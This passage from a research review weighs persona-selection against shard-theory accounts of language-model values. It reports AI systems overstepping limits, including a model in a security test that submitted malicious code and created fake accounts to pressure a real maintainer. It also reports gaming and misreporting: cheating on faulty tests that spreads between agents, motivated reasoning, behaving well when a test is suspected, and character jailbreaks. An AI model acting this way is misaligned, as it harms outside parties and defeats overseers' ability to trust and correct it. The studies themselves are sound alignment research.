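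The researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training from human feedback, using chat-like prompts. It then looked aligned in chat tests but was still misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps.

Persona selection explains the spread from cheating to sabotage the same way it explains emergent misalignment from insecure code. To explain the later split between chat and agentic tasks, a persona theorist could say that safety training trained the network to portray the Assistant as decent in chat, while agentic tasks still select a cheating persona, or that a single dishonest character learned where to behave well. Shard theory explains the split more simply. In the toy formula, a shard doesn't change while its gate is closed, so rewards in chat would leave the shards for agentic work unchanged. But the same reasoning makes it harder to explain why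 cheating on tests led to sabotage.

More varied safety training reduced the misalignment, but this doesn't favour either account. Under shard theory, varied prompts cover more of the contexts that activate shards, while under persona selection they provide more evidence about what the Assistant is like.

A better test would check whether different kinds of misbehaviour occur in the same runs. Suppose the model sabotages a task in 12% of runs and lies to its user about something unrelated in 12% of runs. If separate shards cause the two behaviours independently, both should appear in about 1.4% of runs. If a malicious character appears in some runs and causes both, both could appear in as many as 12%. Researchers would have to repeat exactly the same task in every run, because some tasks might lead to more misbehaviour of every kind.

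### How conversations move the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the model's activations over its replies in each role it played well enough, and did the same for its replies as the default Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the default Assistant's average minus the average over the roles. A reply's position along this direction measures how Assistant-like the model is at that point.

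The activations have thousands of dimensions, but between 4 and 19 were enough to capture 70% of the variation among roles. A persona could be described briefly only if a few dimensions captured most of this variation. In all three models, the dimension with the most variation ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers, with the default Assistant near the consultants' end. However, the persona dimensions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the replies.

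Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training. Running the base version of Gemma on the same replies gave nearly identical dimensions. Steering the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B towards the Assistant as they completed sentences such as "My job is to" produced more descriptions of therapists and consultants, and fewer of people with a religious purpose. The Assistant's association with being an AI apparently came later.

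Steering the finished models showed that the axis affects behaviour. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger steering produced mystical talk about a god of the code.

Lu and colleagues also tried capping, which leaves the activations alone unless they fall too far from the Assistant's end of the axis. If v is the axis, h is the activation and τ is the lowest position allowed, capping replaces h with

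h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. Applied across several layers of Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to character jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Since the jailbreaks covered 44 categories of harm, one direction evidently influences many kinds of bad behaviour. The harmful replies that remained may have had other causes.

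To see what happens without a jailbreak, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the Assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or explored AI self-awareness. In one example, Llama drifted so far while talking with a simulated user in distress that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

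The timing of this shift suggests a response to what the user has just said, even though the shift looks like the Assistant giving way to another character. The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. If the network were gradually gathering evidence about who the Assistant is, earlier messages should matter more. Gates that respond to the current situation would fit these results better, although the latest message also reflects the conversation so far and may carry some of its influence.

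Position on the axis also doesn't fully capture character. Qwen tended to answer a harmful question on the next turn more often when a role had taken it further from the Assistant, but the correlation was moderate. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

The missing experiment would give a model the same final message after different conversations. After either a long therapy conversation or a long coding conversation, researchers could ask it to fix the same bug, judge the same weak poem and help with the same dangerous task. If the therapy conversation changed the model's character, its honesty and caution should change as well as its tone, and the changes should persist when the subject changes. If the conversation only activated a few context-dependent tendencies, the model should return to normal as soon as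 the user pastes in some code.

### The Assistant's preferences in the user's turn

In the persona account, the Assistant is distinct from the other characters in a conversation, including the user. Marks and colleagues report an experiment that blurs this distinction. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign a dice probability problem if it lands heads, or a program to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The first is among Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite tasks and the second is among its least favourite. The message stops just before the result, so the network must continue it as the user.

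The post-trained model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers then made 50 versions by pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and swapping which side of the coin stood for which task. The model still assigned a much higher probability to the outcome it preferred, so a bias towards the word "heads" can't explain the result. Its base model usually stayed near 50%, so post-training must have introduced the bias towards the preferred outcome.

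It is odd for a character's preferences to show up here, because no character decides how a coin lands. Marks and colleagues describe several possible explanations. The network might have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's, as the shoggoth view holds. It might have learned to predict stories in which events tend to go the Assistant's way. Or the Assistant's traits might leak into everything the network writes, perhaps including every other character, which is called persona leakage. The Assistant is still the only source of goals under persona leakage, but the idea of a switch between personas is weaker, because knowing who is speaking is less useful for predicting behaviour if every speaker is partly the Assistant.

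A shard theorist could propose a shard that avoids harmful tasks, with a gate that responds to the task regardless of whose turn it is. This fits what happened when Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document that promised instructions for making anthrax. The model always changed the subject, although the text was not laid out as a conversation. A simple reflex against dangerous words would not explain the behaviour with the coin, because the request about the water supply is in the message whichever way the coin lands. The shard would have to respond to what the Assistant will be asked to do next, which requires the connection to a world model that Pope and Turner describe.

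Researchers could separate these readings by comparing other traits of the users that the base and post-trained models write. If the whole Assistant persona has carried over to the post-trained model's users, they should also be more polite, more careful with facts and less inclined to swear. They should otherwise resemble the base model's users if only an aversion to harmful tasks has carried over. Repeating the coin flip with two harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant finds dull, would show whether the effect extends beyond avoiding harm.

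### Judging an action harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The test had real internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

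The model had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. If it sincerely believed this, the incident would reveal a mistake about its situation more than a defect in its values. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did by replaying the incident with simulated responses (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Before each replay, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

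After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay, so the evidence changed its stated judgement but not its actions. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models tested in these replays, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often continued attacking in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would do harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

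This is the clearest case of two behaviours that should go together in a decent character but don't. Shard theory would say that the question activates a shard for judging harm, while a long and difficult task activates one for finishing the work. Training that rewarded good judgement in answers may have done little to improve judgement during tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long tasks, but they lacked the details of Mythos 5's training that they would need to check this.

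A persona theorist can reply that people often condemn in general what they excuse in themselves. Mythos 5's excuses also resembled familiar human ones. When it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument about the maintainer, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model they compared, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by a desire to complete the task. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic's assessment also found severe overreach and dishonesty.

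This defence makes the persona account less useful for predicting behaviour. "A decent assistant that makes excuses when it wants to finish something" is still a character, but nobody would have predicted the attack by asking what a helpful and honest assistant would do. The defence also doesn't cover every run. Explicit consideration of harm to real people appeared in only 11% to 57% of the replays where models attacked, depending on the model. The other attack replays contained no visible excuse to explain.

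Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the scope of its task.

| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The lower rates for newer Anthropic models may reflect better values, or they may be another effect of context, in this case the suspicion of being tested. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer models considered this much more often. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could get the same score as one that cares about the maintainer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic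 and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tools were returning invented results.

Researchers could test other traits at the moment of the attack, such as whether the model also misleads its own user about its progress or becomes careless with a stranger's private data unrelated to the challenge. If these traits change together, and return to normal when someone asks a direct question, the task has probably brought out a different character. If only the model's judgement about the obstacle changes, a shard for completing the task is the better explanation. Researchers could also ask during the task whether the attack would harm anyone, and leave the answer in the conversation. A model that keeps its character consistent should be less likely to attack someone it has just said would be harmed.

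### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's context can also include other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that no correct solution could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents that saw a record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated when the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

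Most of these experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, but other OpenAI models responded in the same direction.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

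Vaid had predicted that acceptance would matter, because people tend to break rules when they see others do so with approval, and language models learn from human text. This is close to a persona prediction, and cheating did fall, from 96% to 68%, when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But so many agents still cheated that the example itself must have had an effect, perhaps by showing them how to pass the test.

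One comparison fits persona selection less well. An agent's own past behaviour should be better evidence about its character than a teammate's, but fewer agents cheated when Vaid presented the same cheat as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) than when it appeared as a teammate's work (all 84). Both rates are so high that the difference may not mean much, and a persona theorist could say that the Assistant is a conformist. Still, the result is not evidence that agents were mainly learning what sort of character they were.

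The shard explanation is that the label "accepted" resembles the success signals that coding models learned to pursue through reinforcement. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when they saw an empty record and weren't told this.

The agents may also have concluded that the rule no longer applied, without much change in the character or in the strength of any shard. A generally honest character might well break a rule that it thought everyone had dropped. Vaid examined this explanation in Llama-3.1-8B by training a simple classifier on the model's activations to detect statements that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 is the level when the model works alone and 1 is the level after explicit permission, the score was 0.49 after the model saw an accepted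 cheat and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without labels.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, even though the new problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on keeping the conversation. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

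This carry-over is a weak test of character because both problems were programming tasks with a faulty test, so the same shard could respond to both. A better experiment would place a request unrelated to programming between the two problems. If seeing a cheat accepted has made the agent a less honest character, it should become more willing to praise a bad poem or hide a mistake from a customer. If the agent only thinks that the coding rule has been lifted, its answers to unrelated requests should stay the same, and a reminder that the rule still applies should stop the cheating on the next problem.

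## Evidence on how unified a model's values are

"Unified values" can mean three things. A model's choices may be consistent enough to fit a single ranking, its statements about its values may match its actions, and its values may survive pressure or further training. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, its choices may fit a single ranking even though it describes that ranking inaccurately.

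Persona selection allows a range of Assistant personas, and shard theory allows shards to merge, so neither account simply predicts that a model's values will be unified or disunified. The expectations below are reconstructions from the strong version of each account.

| | Strong persona account | Strong shard account |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent choices | About as consistent as a person's, within one persona | Consistent wherever the same shards are active |
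| Statements match actions | Roughly, with gaps that suit the character | Only where reward has shaped both, because describing a value and acting on it are different contexts |
| Stability | Many values move together when the evidence about character changes | A value moves when something activates or retrains its own shards |

### Choices that fit a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders, then looked for one set of utilities that would explain all of a model's choices. In their statistical model, outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and

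P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the model, the better this formula fitted. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin-flip choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

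This is good evidence of consistency but little evidence of what produces it. The toy formula for shards gives every option a numerical score, and preferences based on such scores can't form a cycle. A hundred unconnected shards would therefore pass the test, provided that their gates didn't depend on which options were available.

A model that plays several characters can fail a test for consistent preferences even if each character would pass it. Suppose a model is equally likely to play any of three characters, who rank three outcomes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the choices the model makes most often form a cycle.

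Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They turned each of 100 of the same outcomes into a seven-step ladder by varying the property that makes it desirable. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to that person feeling happier than ever before. They compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes from outside the ladder. A model that prefers mild happiness to some alternative should also prefer intense happiness to that alternative.

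When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But their likelihood of choosing a step over outside alternatives rose or stayed level all the way up in only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences. *Incoherent Values?*, a web summary by the researchers' lab, MINT, describes GLM-4.5 choosing between human happiness and saving an alligator. At two points on the ladder, the model became less likely to choose happiness when the happiness was made stronger.

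The test counts a dip from 50% to 48% as a failure but passes a model that never changes its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80.1%, but its average curve was notably flat, so part of that score may reflect choices that hardly responded to the ladder. Most of the failures were small, and the closest steadily rising curve fitted the average model's choices very well, with an R² of 0.93.

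### Scale, reasoning and training

Ajayi and colleagues did not find that larger models were more coherent. In one model family, the middle-sized model was the most coherent, and letting a model reason before answering improved coherence more than making it bigger.

| Model | Sequences without a dip, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
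| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Both studies may be right. Many of the 500 outcomes differ enormously in importance, so cycles are easy to avoid, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. Ajayi and colleagues also note that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, so it is hard to isolate the effect of size.

In the base version of GLM-4.5, only 10.1% of sequences were free of dips, compared with 79.5% in the post-trained version with reasoning off. MINT calls this strong support for the view that a base model is a superposition of personas and that post-training selects among them.

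That claim is too strong. The researchers scored the base model by its token probabilities and the other models by counting choices over 20 trials. A probability can fall very slightly, but counts often tie, and a tie counts as a pass. On the more forgiving measure, how well a steadily rising curve fits the results, the base model scored slightly higher than the post-trained one (0.964 versus 0.957). A superposition of characters also does not by itself predict dips. If every character prefers more happiness to less, and the mixture of characters stays the same from step to step, the average must rise too. Dips require characters who disagree about whether more happiness is better, or wording that changes which character or shard is active.

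Models may well be less consistent on subjects that people disagree about. With reasoning on, they avoided dips in 89% of sequences about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the contradictions of their training text on contested subjects. A single character with firm opinions would be at least as consistent about freedom as about life and species, so this pattern is some evidence against a unified Assistant.

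Developers also train for coherence directly. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) lists training for self-consistency and for a stable persona among the pressures towards coherence, and cites Berg and Kaiser's study of OLMo-2-32B. The base model already had an internal representation of how good or bad things were, but its choices hardly depended on that representation until developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This training apparently connected an existing evaluation to the model's decisions. Both accounts fit this result, since the evaluation might belong to a character or might feed many separate shards.

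Training a character can change a model's preferences without unifying them, since the new preferences could still conflict with each other. *Open Character Training* (2025) measured which traits small models chose to express before and after such training, and found that their choices changed even when the models were told to pick a trait at random.

### Values in conversation and in conflict

Forced choices between outcomes are unlike what assistants normally do. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) catalogues more than 3,300 values that Claude expressed in real conversations. Some, such as transparency, appeared across many kinds of conversation, but many were specific to certain contexts, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events. Claude echoed the user's values in 20.1% of the conversations where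 it strongly supported those values and in 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them.

Both a collection of shards and a single character would produce this variety. Someone who cares about both boundaries and accuracy has little reason to mention accuracy to a person going through a divorce. Counting how often a value appears can't distinguish between these explanations, because the subject of the conversation determines which values are relevant. Cases where two values conflict are more informative.

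A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave, and its principles sometimes contradict one another or leave a case open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated over 300,000 such cases and gave them to twelve models. Where the models disagreed most, they violated specifications 5 to 13 times as often. Models from different families also made systematically different trade-offs, which the paper attributes to implicit character. When a specification doesn't settle a case, something else in the model determines its response, with some regularity.

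In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (2026), Tim Hua and colleagues tested how consistently language models rank values. Using 43,960 questions, they fitted a strength to each value, so that a value with strength θ₁ beats one with strength θ₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(θ₂ − θ₁)), after adjusting for questions phrased to favour one side. They then used these strengths to predict the outcomes of conflicts they had left out of the fitting.

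| Model | Held-out conflicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so one fixed ranking describes Grok-4 and Claude well but the OpenAI models in the table poorly. For the OpenAI models, either which value takes priority depends heavily on context, as the strong shard account predicts, or the value labels fit poorly.

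Hua and colleagues also had an AI auditor hold longer conversations with four models about 20 pairs of values. The rankings predicted better than chance which value would win, especially when the two values differed greatly in strength. But they mostly failed to predict refusals. Rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values didn't make it more willing to help, except possibly for Grok-4. Hua and colleagues suggest that training has installed something like hard rules that override other values. These rules could be part of the character, as an honest person may refuse to lie whatever the benefit, or they could come from a filter outside it.

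### What models say and what they do

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank entities that a user might donate to. The models gave similar rankings whether they compared entities in pairs or listed them all in order (correlations of about 0.91). They recommended donations in nearly the same order (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) and refused more often to advise on entities they ranked lower.

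The models' reasons for refusing also varied with how much they preferred the entity. With the most-preferred entities, three of the models almost always said that donating was a personal decision. With the least-preferred ones, they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time and cited neutrality in more than a quarter of refusals, so even appeals to neutrality reflected their preferences.

The preferences barely affected the models' work. When a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for one of the entities, two models did better for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point. Two others showed no clear effect, and one tended to do worse for entities it preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks with tools, though they had too few trials to detect a small one.

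In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their open-ended work. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund some outcome if the model won. Utilities fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted 94.4% of its held-out choices. Other models then judged pairs of pieces without seeing the prompts.

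| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better or worse, but their preferences had no detectable effect on how well they wrote. A shard theorist can say that whatever settles a forced choice isn't active while the model writes an essay. A persona theorist can say that the Assistant is a professional who does equally good work for causes it likes and dislikes, but is reluctant to help cause harm. The effect of the phrase "world-class" fits the persona account, although the phrase may just work as another request for effort.

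These readings predict different results if the model plays a different character. Researchers could ask it to play a consultant who openly works harder for favourite clients, without saying which clients those are. If the model's own ranking then predicted the quality of its work, the preferences would be available to the writer, and the Assistant's professionalism would have been what kept them from affecting the work. If the ranking still didn't predict quality, it would look like a habit in how the model answers forced-choice questions.

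Part of the gap may come from the format of the questions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that most studies force a choice between two options. A model that doesn't care either way must still pick one, so the results mix genuine preferences with other influences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes a higher standard, that a measured preference should explain behaviour in quite different strategic games and match independent measurements. In the AI Security Institute incident, Mythos 5 continued an attack that it would call harmful when asked, which suggests that the gap isn't confined to trivial preferences.

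### Stability under pressure and further training

Some preferences shift easily. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games, more so than people in similar experiments. Hiding the game's social context or steering the models' activations moved their choices away from equality.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, examined how stable a model's values are when the researchers control all of its post-training. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and trained base models on mixtures of the two sides' answers. When the data leaned toward one side, the model leaned further that way than the data did. It also leaned that way, though less strongly, on questions it wasn't trained on, as the persona account predicts if partisan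 answers suggest a partisan speaker.

They then compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had reached the same political lean by different routes, and tried several ways of reversing the models' answers. The table shows the share of answers that switched to the other party's position, for models that leaned Democratic after two stages.

| Lean after the first stage | Prompt orders the opposite answer | Last stage of training scaled down | Further training on opposite answers |
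|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

A strict Bayesian reading of persona selection explains the first two rows, because two stages of Democratic answers are more evidence about the speaker than one and should make the character harder to dislodge. It doesn't explain why the third group resisted the prompt best. That group had seen evidence for both parties, so its character should have been the least settled. In shard theory, an agent's values depend on its path through training, but the theory doesn't predict this particular pattern.

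Two features of the design limit the conclusions we can draw. Scaling down the last stage moves a model back towards its earlier state, so the design itself produces part of the 59%. And "Democratic" covers any model that sides with Democrats on more than 60% of the answers matching either party, so the groups may differ in how strongly they lean at the end. A cleaner test would train two copies by the same method on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence together, so the order should make no difference, and any lasting difference between the copies would count against the strict Bayesian version.

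### A model's picture of itself

Some writers look for the source of unity in a lasting character or in a model's picture of itself. Jan Kulveit's *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (2024) describes a surface layer of reflex-like responses, a character layer with stable traits, and a predictive layer beneath both. On this report's reading, the surface layer resembles a set of narrow shards and the character layer resembles a persona. *On the Functional Self of LLMs* (2025), a research agenda by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, asks whether models acquire a lasting character of their own and how it interacts with their self-model (what they represent as true of themselves).

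A self-model could be the common cause that the bundle view requires. If the network represents "I am honest" and that representation activates the separate shards for admitting mistakes, correcting users and declining to flatter them, the shards would behave like one character. The self-model could also be a description learned from text about AI, with no influence on the shards.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how accurately models predict their own behavior. They used nine evaluations to measure how often models showed behaviors such as giving in to pushback, cheating and lying under pressure, then asked the models to predict their own rates in different conditions. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their actual rates (0.04 on average). The average correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the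 exact test questions.

Models predicted just as well, at 0.28, when asked about capable AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was more accurate, at 0.35. Larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones. Putting "you" in the question mainly made the answers more flattering. When models saw only a description, it lowered the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points.

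Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text, but little knowledge of themselves in particular. Related work is consistent with this. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study in which different models stated almost identical values, far more alike than people's, but often behaved in ways that didn't match them. Hua and colleagues found that the value rankings of Claude and Grok, inferred from their replies, were negatively correlated.

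A shared, generic self-image can't explain why Claude's priorities differ from Grok's. It could still push both towards the usual traits of an AI assistant, but if it governed their behaviour closely, the generic predictions should have been much more accurate. A persona variable could still coordinate shards even if the model can't report it. People with a recognisable character often describe it badly, and the fine-tuned models that gave harmful legal advice while calling themselves aligned show how much a model's self-description can differ from its behaviour.

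It may also be unclear whose self the model would be representing. The essay *The Bleeding Mind* argues that personas lack clear borders. This fits the coin-flip experiment, where the Assistant's preferences affected what the network wrote for the user. Lee and colleagues (2025), cited by Slama and colleagues, found that models' value orientations stayed stable under many different persona prompts. These stable values might come from an Assistant that influences every role, or from something that doesn't depend on the character at all.

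Researchers can find out whether a self-model causes anything only by changing it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, which improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour. That change might be a side effect of extra training, or the models might have begun to act on the description. Training on false records would distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents stating that it readily admits mistakes, a second on the same documents about a different AI, and a third on documents stating that it hides its mistakes. None of the documents would include examples of either behaviour. If a self-model coordinates shards, the first copy should become more willing to admit mistakes and the third less willing, and related traits such as flattery and candour about uncertainty should change too. The second copy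 should change much less.
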